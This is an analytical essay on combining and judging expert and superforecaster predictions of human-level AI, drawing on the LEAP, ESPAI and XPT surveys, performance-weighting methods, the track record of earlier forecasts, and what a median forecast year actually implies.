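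The same answer can also reflect different beliefs. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish" about ForecastBench. Many who predicted an early win for AI also argued that it would mean little, because the human score stays fixed while each new AI system gets another chance to beat it.

Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. In LEAP's first three waves, the researchers made 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had between 68 and 119 people, so the comparisons could have missed small differences. Still, the result makes it less likely that the economists on LEAP's panel are the reason its date for AGI is later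 than ESPAI's date for HLMI, even though HLMI is the harder target.

The LEAP panel's forecasts also cast some doubt on the idea that inside knowledge leads to short timelines. The panel's 76 industry staff didn't consistently expect faster progress than its other experts, although only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Company leaders' forecasts are far from the panel's. Elon Musk agreed in August 2025 with a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, while the median LEAP expert expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by then.

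The weights given to LEAP's experts and superforecasters hardly affect its central estimate for AGI, because any weighted average of their median years falls between 2047 and 2050. Including Metaculus or company leaders could change the estimate much more, though their forecasts use different definitions.

### An experiment in persuasion

If experts and superforecasters could argue until they agreed, nobody would need to choose weights for them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one aim of the XPT was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

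The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They then read another team's arguments before settling on their answers. The organizers rewarded accuracy, persuasive explanations and good predictions of what other participants would forecast.

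The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold difference.

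The format may be part of the explanation. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week and teammates they knew little about beyond an anonymous username. One commenter reported that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant had wanted live calls to explore the disagreements, and another thought smaller teams would have been more engaging.

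About 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Comparing the two groups' forecasts therefore does not cleanly test subject knowledge against forecasting skill.

It is also weaker evidence about timelines than about danger. According to a finding quoted in the comments, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. People can expect similar AI at similar times and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

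Agreement wouldn't necessarily have made the forecasts better, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the Delphi method, which seeks consensus through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. It might have brought the XPT groups closer together, but the students in Lorenz's experiment converged without making their collective estimate significantly more accurate.

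Giving the two groups equal weight is still reasonable for someone who can't tell which is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall on 38 resolved questions, which gives little reason to prefer either. The equally weighted average of 3% and 0.38% is about 1.7%. That average reflects an outsider's uncertainty about whom to believe, and a report shouldn't present it as a view the groups reached together.

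### Weighting people by their performance

Roger Cooke, whose comparison of pooling methods appears above, developed a way to set weights by testing the experts. In his "classical model", an analyst asks each expert several questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The expert usually answers each question with a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and in each of the two ranges between them 45% of the time.

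The analyst then calculates two scores. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match these percentages at least as badly by chance. The informativeness score, I, is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. The weight is

wᵢ ∝ Cᵢ × Iᵢ if Cᵢ is at or above a chosen cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first expert, five true answers fall between the low and middle values, four between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. For the second, two fall below the low value, three between the low and middle values, two between the middle and high values, and three above the high value, so half of the true answers fall outside ranges that should contain 90% of them. Their calibration scores are about 0.68 and 0.014. Even if the second expert's ranges are three times as informative,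 the first expert gets about 94% of the weight. If the method gives no weight to experts with calibration scores below 0.05, the first expert gets all of it.

The method is attractive because most of the experts in Cooke's 49 studies were poorly calibrated, and equal weighting counts them as much as the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the remaining 20%. On a measure that combines calibration and informativeness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Their main advantage was narrower ranges, though these were somewhat less well calibrated.

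Equal weights are hard to beat. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, found that on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, weighting experts by performance had no significant advantage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that a simple median keeps doing quite well in the large literature on cleverer ways to combine forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12.2 years. The best possible weights, 60% and 40%, give an average with a typical error of 7.7 years, compared with 7.9 years for equal weights. If a short test makes the worse forecaster look better and the analyst reverses the best weights, the typical error is 8.3 years. Compared with equal weights, a correct ranking reduces the error by about two months, while a mistaken one increases it by about five. Performance weights are worth using when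 experts differ greatly in skill and the test is long enough to show the difference.

### Test questions for AI timelines

Suitable test questions for AI forecasters would cover the same subject as their long-range forecasts, but over a shorter period. LEAP already asks about scores on mathematics tests, investment in AI, electricity use and driverless taxis. In April 2026 it asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. For many questions it collects 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates, which an analyst could score much as Cooke does.

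A harder problem is that the answers to these questions are correlated. If AI improves faster than most people expect, someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well on mathematics, software and investment. Thirty questions could then amount to only a few independent tests, and the weights would reflect optimism as much as skill. The set should therefore include questions that enthusiasts tend to get wrong, such as how quickly hospitals or armies adopt a tool that already works.

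It is also unclear whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over twenty-five. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to find out, with questions that resolve around 2024, 2030 and 2050, but the full results will come too late to help anyone planning now.

The XPT offers a quicker test, since participants also predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did so most accurately gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every source. But this skill shows only that someone understands the group, and weighting people by it could reward conformity.

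Analysts have weighted forecasters by their own judgment of each one's skill, without testing them. When Epoch AI combined published timelines, its staff estimated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem and used those estimates to set the weights.

LEAP is well placed to do better. It pays panelists for accuracy, using scoring rules that maximize their expected reward when they state their true beliefs. The weights in its November 2025 paper adjust for who replied but not for forecasting skill. As questions resolve, its researchers plan to identify the most accurate panelists and compare their long-term forecasts with everyone else's.

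They have already tried a version of this comparison with the public. They split 832 people into two halves by their accuracy on 24 short-term questions about subjects such as the weather and Meta's share price, then compared the two groups' forecasts about AI. The more accurate group expected less progress in 28% of the forecasts and more in 22%, with no significant difference in the remaining 50%. Giving the better forecasters more weight would not have moved the public's forecasts consistently in either direction. But accuracy on questions about share prices is weak evidence of understanding AI, so the result could be different for experts tested on AI itself.

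## How earlier average forecasts have turned out

Nobody can fully score a forecast of human-level AI until such AI exists or the forecast's dates have passed, as they have for some old predictions. Panels have also forecast smaller steps, such as test scores and mathematical proofs, and the outcomes of many of those forecasts are now known.

### Predictions made before 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, started with a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950 and selected the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human cognitive ability. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date in a group forecast. If a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, he kept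 that date without adjusting it.

This makes the predictions easy to compare, but it treats a firm prediction and a 50% estimate as the same thing. If someone gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2000, its failure to arrive by then didn't prove them wrong, because they had also given a 50% chance that it wouldn't.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but many fell a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work look relevant but is too distant for anyone to prove the researcher wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive at the end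 of their own lives, just in time to save them. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts predict no differently from anyone else rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error.

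Armstrong then compared four groups. The share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". He still sees a preference for 10 to 25 years in the first three groups.

That preference doesn't prove the forecasters were irrational. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year will always say it has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. But as the years passed without AI, that person should gradually have lost confidence in the 3.4% estimate, which implies only a one-in-eight chance that AI doesn't arrive in sixty years.

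People who publish predictions may also be unusual. The database seems to count Michie's 1972 poll as a single prediction, although most of its 67 respondents apparently didn't expect human-level AI before 2014. The early failures are therefore weak evidence about how accurate the average of a proper survey would have been.

### What the XPT participants expected in 2022

The XPT is a fairer test of group forecasts because participants gave probabilities and the organizers scored every question that had an outcome, which was 38 of the 172 by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

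| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these four results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Events that a calibrated forecaster considers unlikely still happen at a predictable rate, but four out of four is a poor result. The four errors weren't independent, though. The participants answered before the release of ChatGPT, and anyone who underestimated what larger language models could do would have been too low on all four questions.

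The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Adjusting all the participants' forecasts on the assumption that experts always underestimate progress would therefore have made their climate forecasts worse.

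Over all 38 questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is good evidence for averaging. But the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended each existing trend, and individual participants didn't even beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The participants did have some skill, since members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below them.

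### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A second group did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. The organizers recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, and the respondents were far from representative of the field. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
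|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
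| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% while the survey was open, so people who answered late had much less progress left to predict. The outcome for RE-Bench comes from one model tested on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

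The forecasts for Cybench were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI concludes from the respondents' written reasons that some hadn't extended the existing trend, and that others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because they suggest an ability to carry out cyberattacks. The second group may have misjudged what companies would report rather than what AI could do.

The largest miss was on revenue, which came in at nearly twice the median forecast. This contrasts with the common view that AI improves quickly on tests while its usefulness grows slowly, which would suggest revenue below the forecasts. Part of the miss comes from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. The three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. But even tripling that figure, at the high end of the growth rates respondents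 mentioned, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 forecasters in the survey, made the same mistake. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having forecast about $17 billion in revenue, which was too low, and having been somewhat too optimistic on nearly every benchmark.

The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. They had doubted that AI would give novices meaningful help in creating such threats. For two other ratings, cybersecurity and model autonomy, they gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance.

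### Millennium Prize Problems

Longer-term forecasts about mathematics have done far worse. In October 2023, ESPAI respondents forecast that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top journals (about 2045) and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem (about 2050).

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Mathematicians had been unable to answer it for about ninety years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of around 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, proved that the equations can break down. The agents took about 88 hours, and checking the proof by computer took another 17.

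The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which two organizations that develop proof-checking tools certified the proof the next day. AI researchers had forecast that this milestone would take 27 years, but it took three.

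LEAP's panel had forecast almost exactly this event. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated, between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by three dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports medians for 2030 of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. For 2040, the experts gave 60%.

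This forecast wasn't necessarily bad, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the timing makes it look worse, because if the 20% is spread evenly over the period to the end of 2030, the chance of a solution within the first year was only about 4%.

The question's wording complicates this, because panelists had to predict when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, would recognize a solution. Its rules require general acceptance among mathematicians and a two-year wait after publication, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2028 for the answer to be "yes" by the end of 2030. A panelist who took this into account and still answered 20% was implying a chance of between 6% and 7% that a solution would be published in the first year.

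Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the Institute interviewed, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on his forecast was Demis Hassabis's claim in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium problem within 18 months. The first solution came about 20 months later, but from OpenAI. Mayland had wondered how far to trust the head of an AI company, and trusting Hassabis more would have improved this forecast.

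The question is still formally open. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and that its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". LEAP may not score the forecast for years, but readers can already judge how well the panel anticipated AI's abilities.

Forecasts made much closer to the event weren't much better. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus users expected a proof of the hypothesis in about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than these figures suggest. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks before the proof appeared.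 Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people can predict "grind", meaning progress from steady work and money, much better than they can predict insight, such as that needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI has blurred this distinction, because companies can now apply more computing power to a problem that seemed to need a new idea. Forecasters who thought mathematics depended on rare human insight did not foresee how quickly this could work.

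These are also the cases people remember. If AI had solved no Millennium problem by 2026, nobody would cite LEAP's 20% as a success, so the miss should count for less than its fame suggests. But it fits the pattern in the XPT, whose organizers didn't choose which results to report.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

LEAP's forecast of task length had a similar problem. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task AI can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

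On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast. The question was about the longest time reached by the end of the year, so the answer could not fall, and a further rise of about 13% would take it past the other two medians. Developers had just doubled the record and had more than seven months left, and AI companies have built stronger models since, so the final figure is very likely to be above all three medians.

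Cotra's forecast for the same series, at 50% success, also fell behind quickly. In January 2026 the record was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of December, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was clearly too low.

### Forecasts that were too early

Some forecasts have also expected too much too soon. Armstrong and Sotala quote a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem as actually did.

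Practical tasks have been harder to forecast than tests, partly because people disagree about whether AI has done them. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Cotra scored these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). By then, several AI systems had earned perfect marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem, and Claude had finished two Pokémon games. Cotra thought AI had also met, in spirit, the harder task of writing a paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal.

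Cotra had expected AI to be able to organize a child's birthday party, but it remained unclear whether it could. All the necessary abilities seemed to exist, but nobody had documented an AI doing it. AI was still far from organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify for such a list are also easier for AI.

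AI Impacts reports that respondents to its 2023 survey expected AI to be able to build a website that processes payments from scratch within five years, and to write a bestselling novel by about 2030. These forecasts may prove too early, but we can't tell yet because the dates haven't passed.

Some forecasters have also moved their dates later, though this did not become a lasting trend. The Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped by two years in the year to February 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo moved to later dates toward the end of 2025, but in 2026 he again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

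### What revisions show about forecasters

A forecaster who has used all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. Someone who is sure to give AI a higher probability next year already has a reason to raise it now. In symbols, if P is today's probability that AI will arrive by some fixed year, and news will either raise it to H, with chance q, or lower it to L, then

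P = q × H + (1 − q) × L

A long run of small upward revisions is consistent with good forecasting. Today's probability has to be the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, but upward and downward revisions don't have to be equally common. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040, and sees an 80% chance that next year's news will raise this to 45%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the probability has to fall to 20%, since 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40. This person expects a small increase in most years and an occasional large drop when progress stalls.

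The rule also applies to probabilities, not median years. Someone who always gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next twelve months has a median that moves one year later every year. If the only news is that human-level AI hasn't arrived, the median year should generally move later, not earlier.

ESPAI's forecast for HLMI moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast time remaining fell by 13 years, from 37 to 24, because about a year had also passed between the surveys. The RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, calls this change a 13-year shift and gives a 48-year shift for FAOL, from 2164 to 2116.

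The 2023 revision was probably a response to news. The HLMI date had hardly changed in the previous six years, so researchers had not been regularly moving it earlier. Then ChatGPT and its successors came out in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, giving researchers strong reason to reconsider their forecasts. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, so a change in the sample could explain a little of the shift.

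By December 2024 the forecast date had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. All three revisions since 2016 have been toward earlier dates, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence of a correctable bias. The mathematics forecasts are better evidence. Even after seeing ChatGPT, the 2023 respondents still expected a long-standing open problem to be solved in about 2050, which was earlier than previous forecasts but not nearly early enough.

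LEAP's panel has revised its forecasts in the same direction. On the ten-level scale of AI's effect on society by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.20 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39. These revisions are more useful than ESPAI's changes because they come from the same people rather than from different samples. If forecasters regularly react too little to news, one revision will predict the next, so a good test of bias would be whether the panelists who raised their forecasts this time raise them again next time.

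According to RAND's review, the shift toward earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But all three kinds of forecast change in response to the same AI systems, so if one changes too little or too much after a new model, the others may well do the same. Forecasters don't always react too little. Thezvi reports that a prediction market on whether someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 went from 5% to more than 50% in about a week after the Riemann proof, and considers this an overreaction.

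### Whether to move the average earlier

If ESPAI's date keeps moving earlier, it is tempting to move it further in advance. The simplest way is to extend the trend in the revisions until the waiting time reaches zero. This gives wildly different answers depending on when one does it:

| Surveys used | Fall in the waiting time | Projected arrival of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 45 years to 37, over six years | About 2050 |
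| 2022 and 2023 | 37 years to 24, over fourteen months | Late 2025 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 24 years to about 18, over fourteen months | About 2028 |

The middle projection has already failed. Like the others, it treats a burst of news as a steady process.

A more careful correction would use the record of past errors, but no single number of years would correct them all. Forecasts were decades too late on mathematics, somewhat too low on cybersecurity, nearly right on RE-Bench and slightly too high on software repair.

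Shifting every forecast earlier is especially hard to justify for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task and so depends on the slowest one. AI reached the mathematics milestone 24 years ahead of ESPAI's forecast, but that doesn't show that machines will wire houses any sooner. If physical tasks are the last ones machines learn to do, HLMI could still arrive on the survey's forecast date, even though half of the milestones came much earlier than forecast.

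Correcting the forecasts task by task makes more sense. AI has overtaken the 2023 forecasts for mathematics and programming, so those forecasts need replacing. Forecasts for tasks with no such record mainly need larger margins of error, because forecasters who can be 24 years too late about one kind of work could be very wrong about another, in either direction. This is a reason to give early dates more probability than ESPAI's respondents did, but not to subtract ten or fifteen years from the average and treat the result as the new best estimate.

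### From two years to twenty

Even an excellent record on forecasts of one to three years would be little help in deciding which twenty-year forecast to believe. In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

The 2025 survey had a similar result for timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

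Epoch AI suggests why such tests don't settle the argument. People can have long timelines because they expect AI to improve slowly on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks have little to do with the work HLMI would have to do. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about the second point. Suppose two forecasters both expect the length of the tasks AI can complete to double every six months, but one thinks human-level AI is ten doublings away and the other thinks forty. They will make the same forecasts for next year and get the same scores, yet one expects human-level AI in five years and the other in twenty.

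Short and long forecasts also require different skills. Over two years, a forecaster can do well by assuming that existing trends will continue, as the simple rule in the XPT did. Over twenty years, the main difficulty is judging when a trend will change, and forecasters get few chances to practise this. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research which found that quick feedback is one of the most important conditions for experts to perform well. People who forecast benchmark scores find out within months whether they were right, but someone who forecasts that human-level AI will arrive in 2047 may not find out before they retire.

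Short-term results are more useful for testing the reasons behind a long-term forecast. A researcher who expected human-level AI after 2050 because AI couldn't produce new mathematics no longer has that reason, and should either find another or change the date. Progress in mathematics doesn't undermine the same forecast if it was made because robots are clumsy. Surveys that record only the year leave out these reasons, so they can't show how much of the average depends on reasons that have already proved wrong.

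One of the XPT questions that resolve in 2030 asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

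## What a central estimate entitles anyone to expect

Even if the average forecast were perfectly calibrated, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 would not fully justify the conclusion "expect human-level AI in 2047", because "expect" is ambiguous. Expecting an event can mean judging it more likely than not, picking it as the single best guess, or relying on it without any provision for being wrong. A 50% year justifies only the first of these, and only for deadlines in that year or later.

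### Likely, best guess or reliable

ESPAI's pooled forecast from 2023 gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Anyone who adopts this forecast should think that HLMI is slightly more likely than not to exist by 2050, but that it probably won't exist by 2040, since a straight line between the first two points gives about 37% for that year. The claim that experts expect human-level AI by 2040 therefore contradicts the survey, although 37% is far from negligible.

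The best guess depends on the penalty for missing. If only the exact year counts, the best guess is the single most likely year. If each additional year of error adds the same penalty, and the event is sure to happen eventually, the best guess is the median. These two years can be far apart. The cumulative probability in the ESPAI forecast rises by about 2.5 percentage points a year until 2031, then by slightly under two points a year until 2047, so its most likely years were probably around the end of the 2020s, nearly two decades before its median.

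A best guess can be more likely to be wrong than right. In LEAP's eighth wave, the experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI's effect on society by 2040 will be at level 8 of Nate Silver's scale, the level of electricity. They gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Level 8 is their best guess, but by their own estimates it has about a two in three chance of being wrong. They give a 70% chance to the less specific claim that AI will reach at least level 8.

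Relying on something takes much more than a 50% chance, though how much more depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a person relies only on things that are at least 80% likely. On the 2023 ESPAI forecast, they can't rely on HLMI existing before 2110. After 2031, they can't rely on its absence because the chance that it has arrived is above 20%, so they have to allow for both possibilities during the 79 years in between.

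A plan that needs several things to go right can be unlikely to succeed even when each of them is more likely than not. If it depends on three independent developments that are each 60% likely, the chance of getting all three is about 22%.

### The LEAP forecast worked through

The median year for AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute reports from LEAP's experts, 2050, holds only if the panel recognizes AGI before 2100, so it isn't a year by which AGI is more likely than not. The outright chance by year t is a product:

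P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, if before 2100)

The median expert gave 80% for the first factor, and conditional chances of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. The overall chance for 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the estimates for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Outright chance |
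|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Someone who holds these views can say that they expect AGI by 2060, but not by 2050 in any sense. If they require 90% before relying on something, they can't rely on AGI arriving this century. Even their 50% year is a poor guess at the date, since AGI has only about a 13% chance of arriving within five years of it.

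The calculation also widens the gap between LEAP's forecast and ESPAI's. Compared on the same basis, the two dates are about ten years apart, not three as LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 suggest. This is because LEAP's date is conditional, while ESPAI's assumes only that nothing badly disrupts science.

These outright figures are approximate, mainly because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the individual products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%. Asked for the chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century, they answer 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But if the answers pair up as 50% with 20%, 80% with 90% and 95% with 50%, the three outright chances of AGI by 2050 are 10%, 72% and 47.5%, and their median is 47.5%. If they pair up as 50% with 50%, 80% with 20% and 95%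 with 90%, the median is 25%.

The error in the 40% figure can't be measured without the panelists' individual answers. Assuming a straight line between 2050 and 2065 matters less, because any plausible curve between those points would move the 50% year by only a few years.

### Whether to adopt the average as one's own view

The discussion so far depends on the reader accepting the experts' average. One good reason for an outsider to accept it is that people learn nearly everything they know about technical subjects from what others tell them. Patients don't rerun a drug's trials before taking it, and they would know less if they insisted on doing so.

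The other reason is that when two forecasters are equally well informed and reason equally well, an outsider who sides with one of them is relying on something irrelevant, such as which of them writes better. Philosophers call this principle the equal weight view. It also applies to the outsider's own hunches. A minister who privately expects human-level AI in 2035, and knows no more about AI than the average survey respondent, has no good reason to give that hunch more weight than any one of the survey's 1,714 answers.

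Testimony only passes on knowledge that the speaker has, and people can answer a questionnaire with a number even when they have no evidence. 80,000 Hours gives some grounds for this worry, with an example of a near-term task in the researchers' own field. In 2022, the surveyed researchers thought that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they said 2025.

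The 2023 respondents also gave a median chance of 10% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Those asked about the chance of HLMI within twenty years gave a median of 30%, even though HLMI would have to do everything an AI researcher does. Different people answered the two questions, but it is hard to see what evidence could support both numbers.

A common reply to sceptics is that if nobody can forecast AGI, nobody can be confident that it is far off, so anyone who rejects the surveys must give up "not for decades" as well as "2047". This is right, but it only leaves early dates open. It gives no reason to put the middle of the distribution in one decade instead of another.

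Deferring to a forecast also seems to require a track record. People trust rain forecasts because they can compare thousands of earlier ones with the weather that followed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Good results on short-term questions can't fully make up for that lack, for the reasons given in the previous section.

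Even forecasters with good records on other subjects disagree about this one. The XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. Samotsvety, a group of especially successful superforecasters who had studied AI more closely, used the same definition and gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Some of the difference comes from timing, because the XPT forecasts date from 2022 and Samotsvety's from 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Samotsvety's members may also have been more inclined than most to think AI matters. But an outsider who decided to trust the forecasters with the best record would still have had to choose between dates eighteen years apart.

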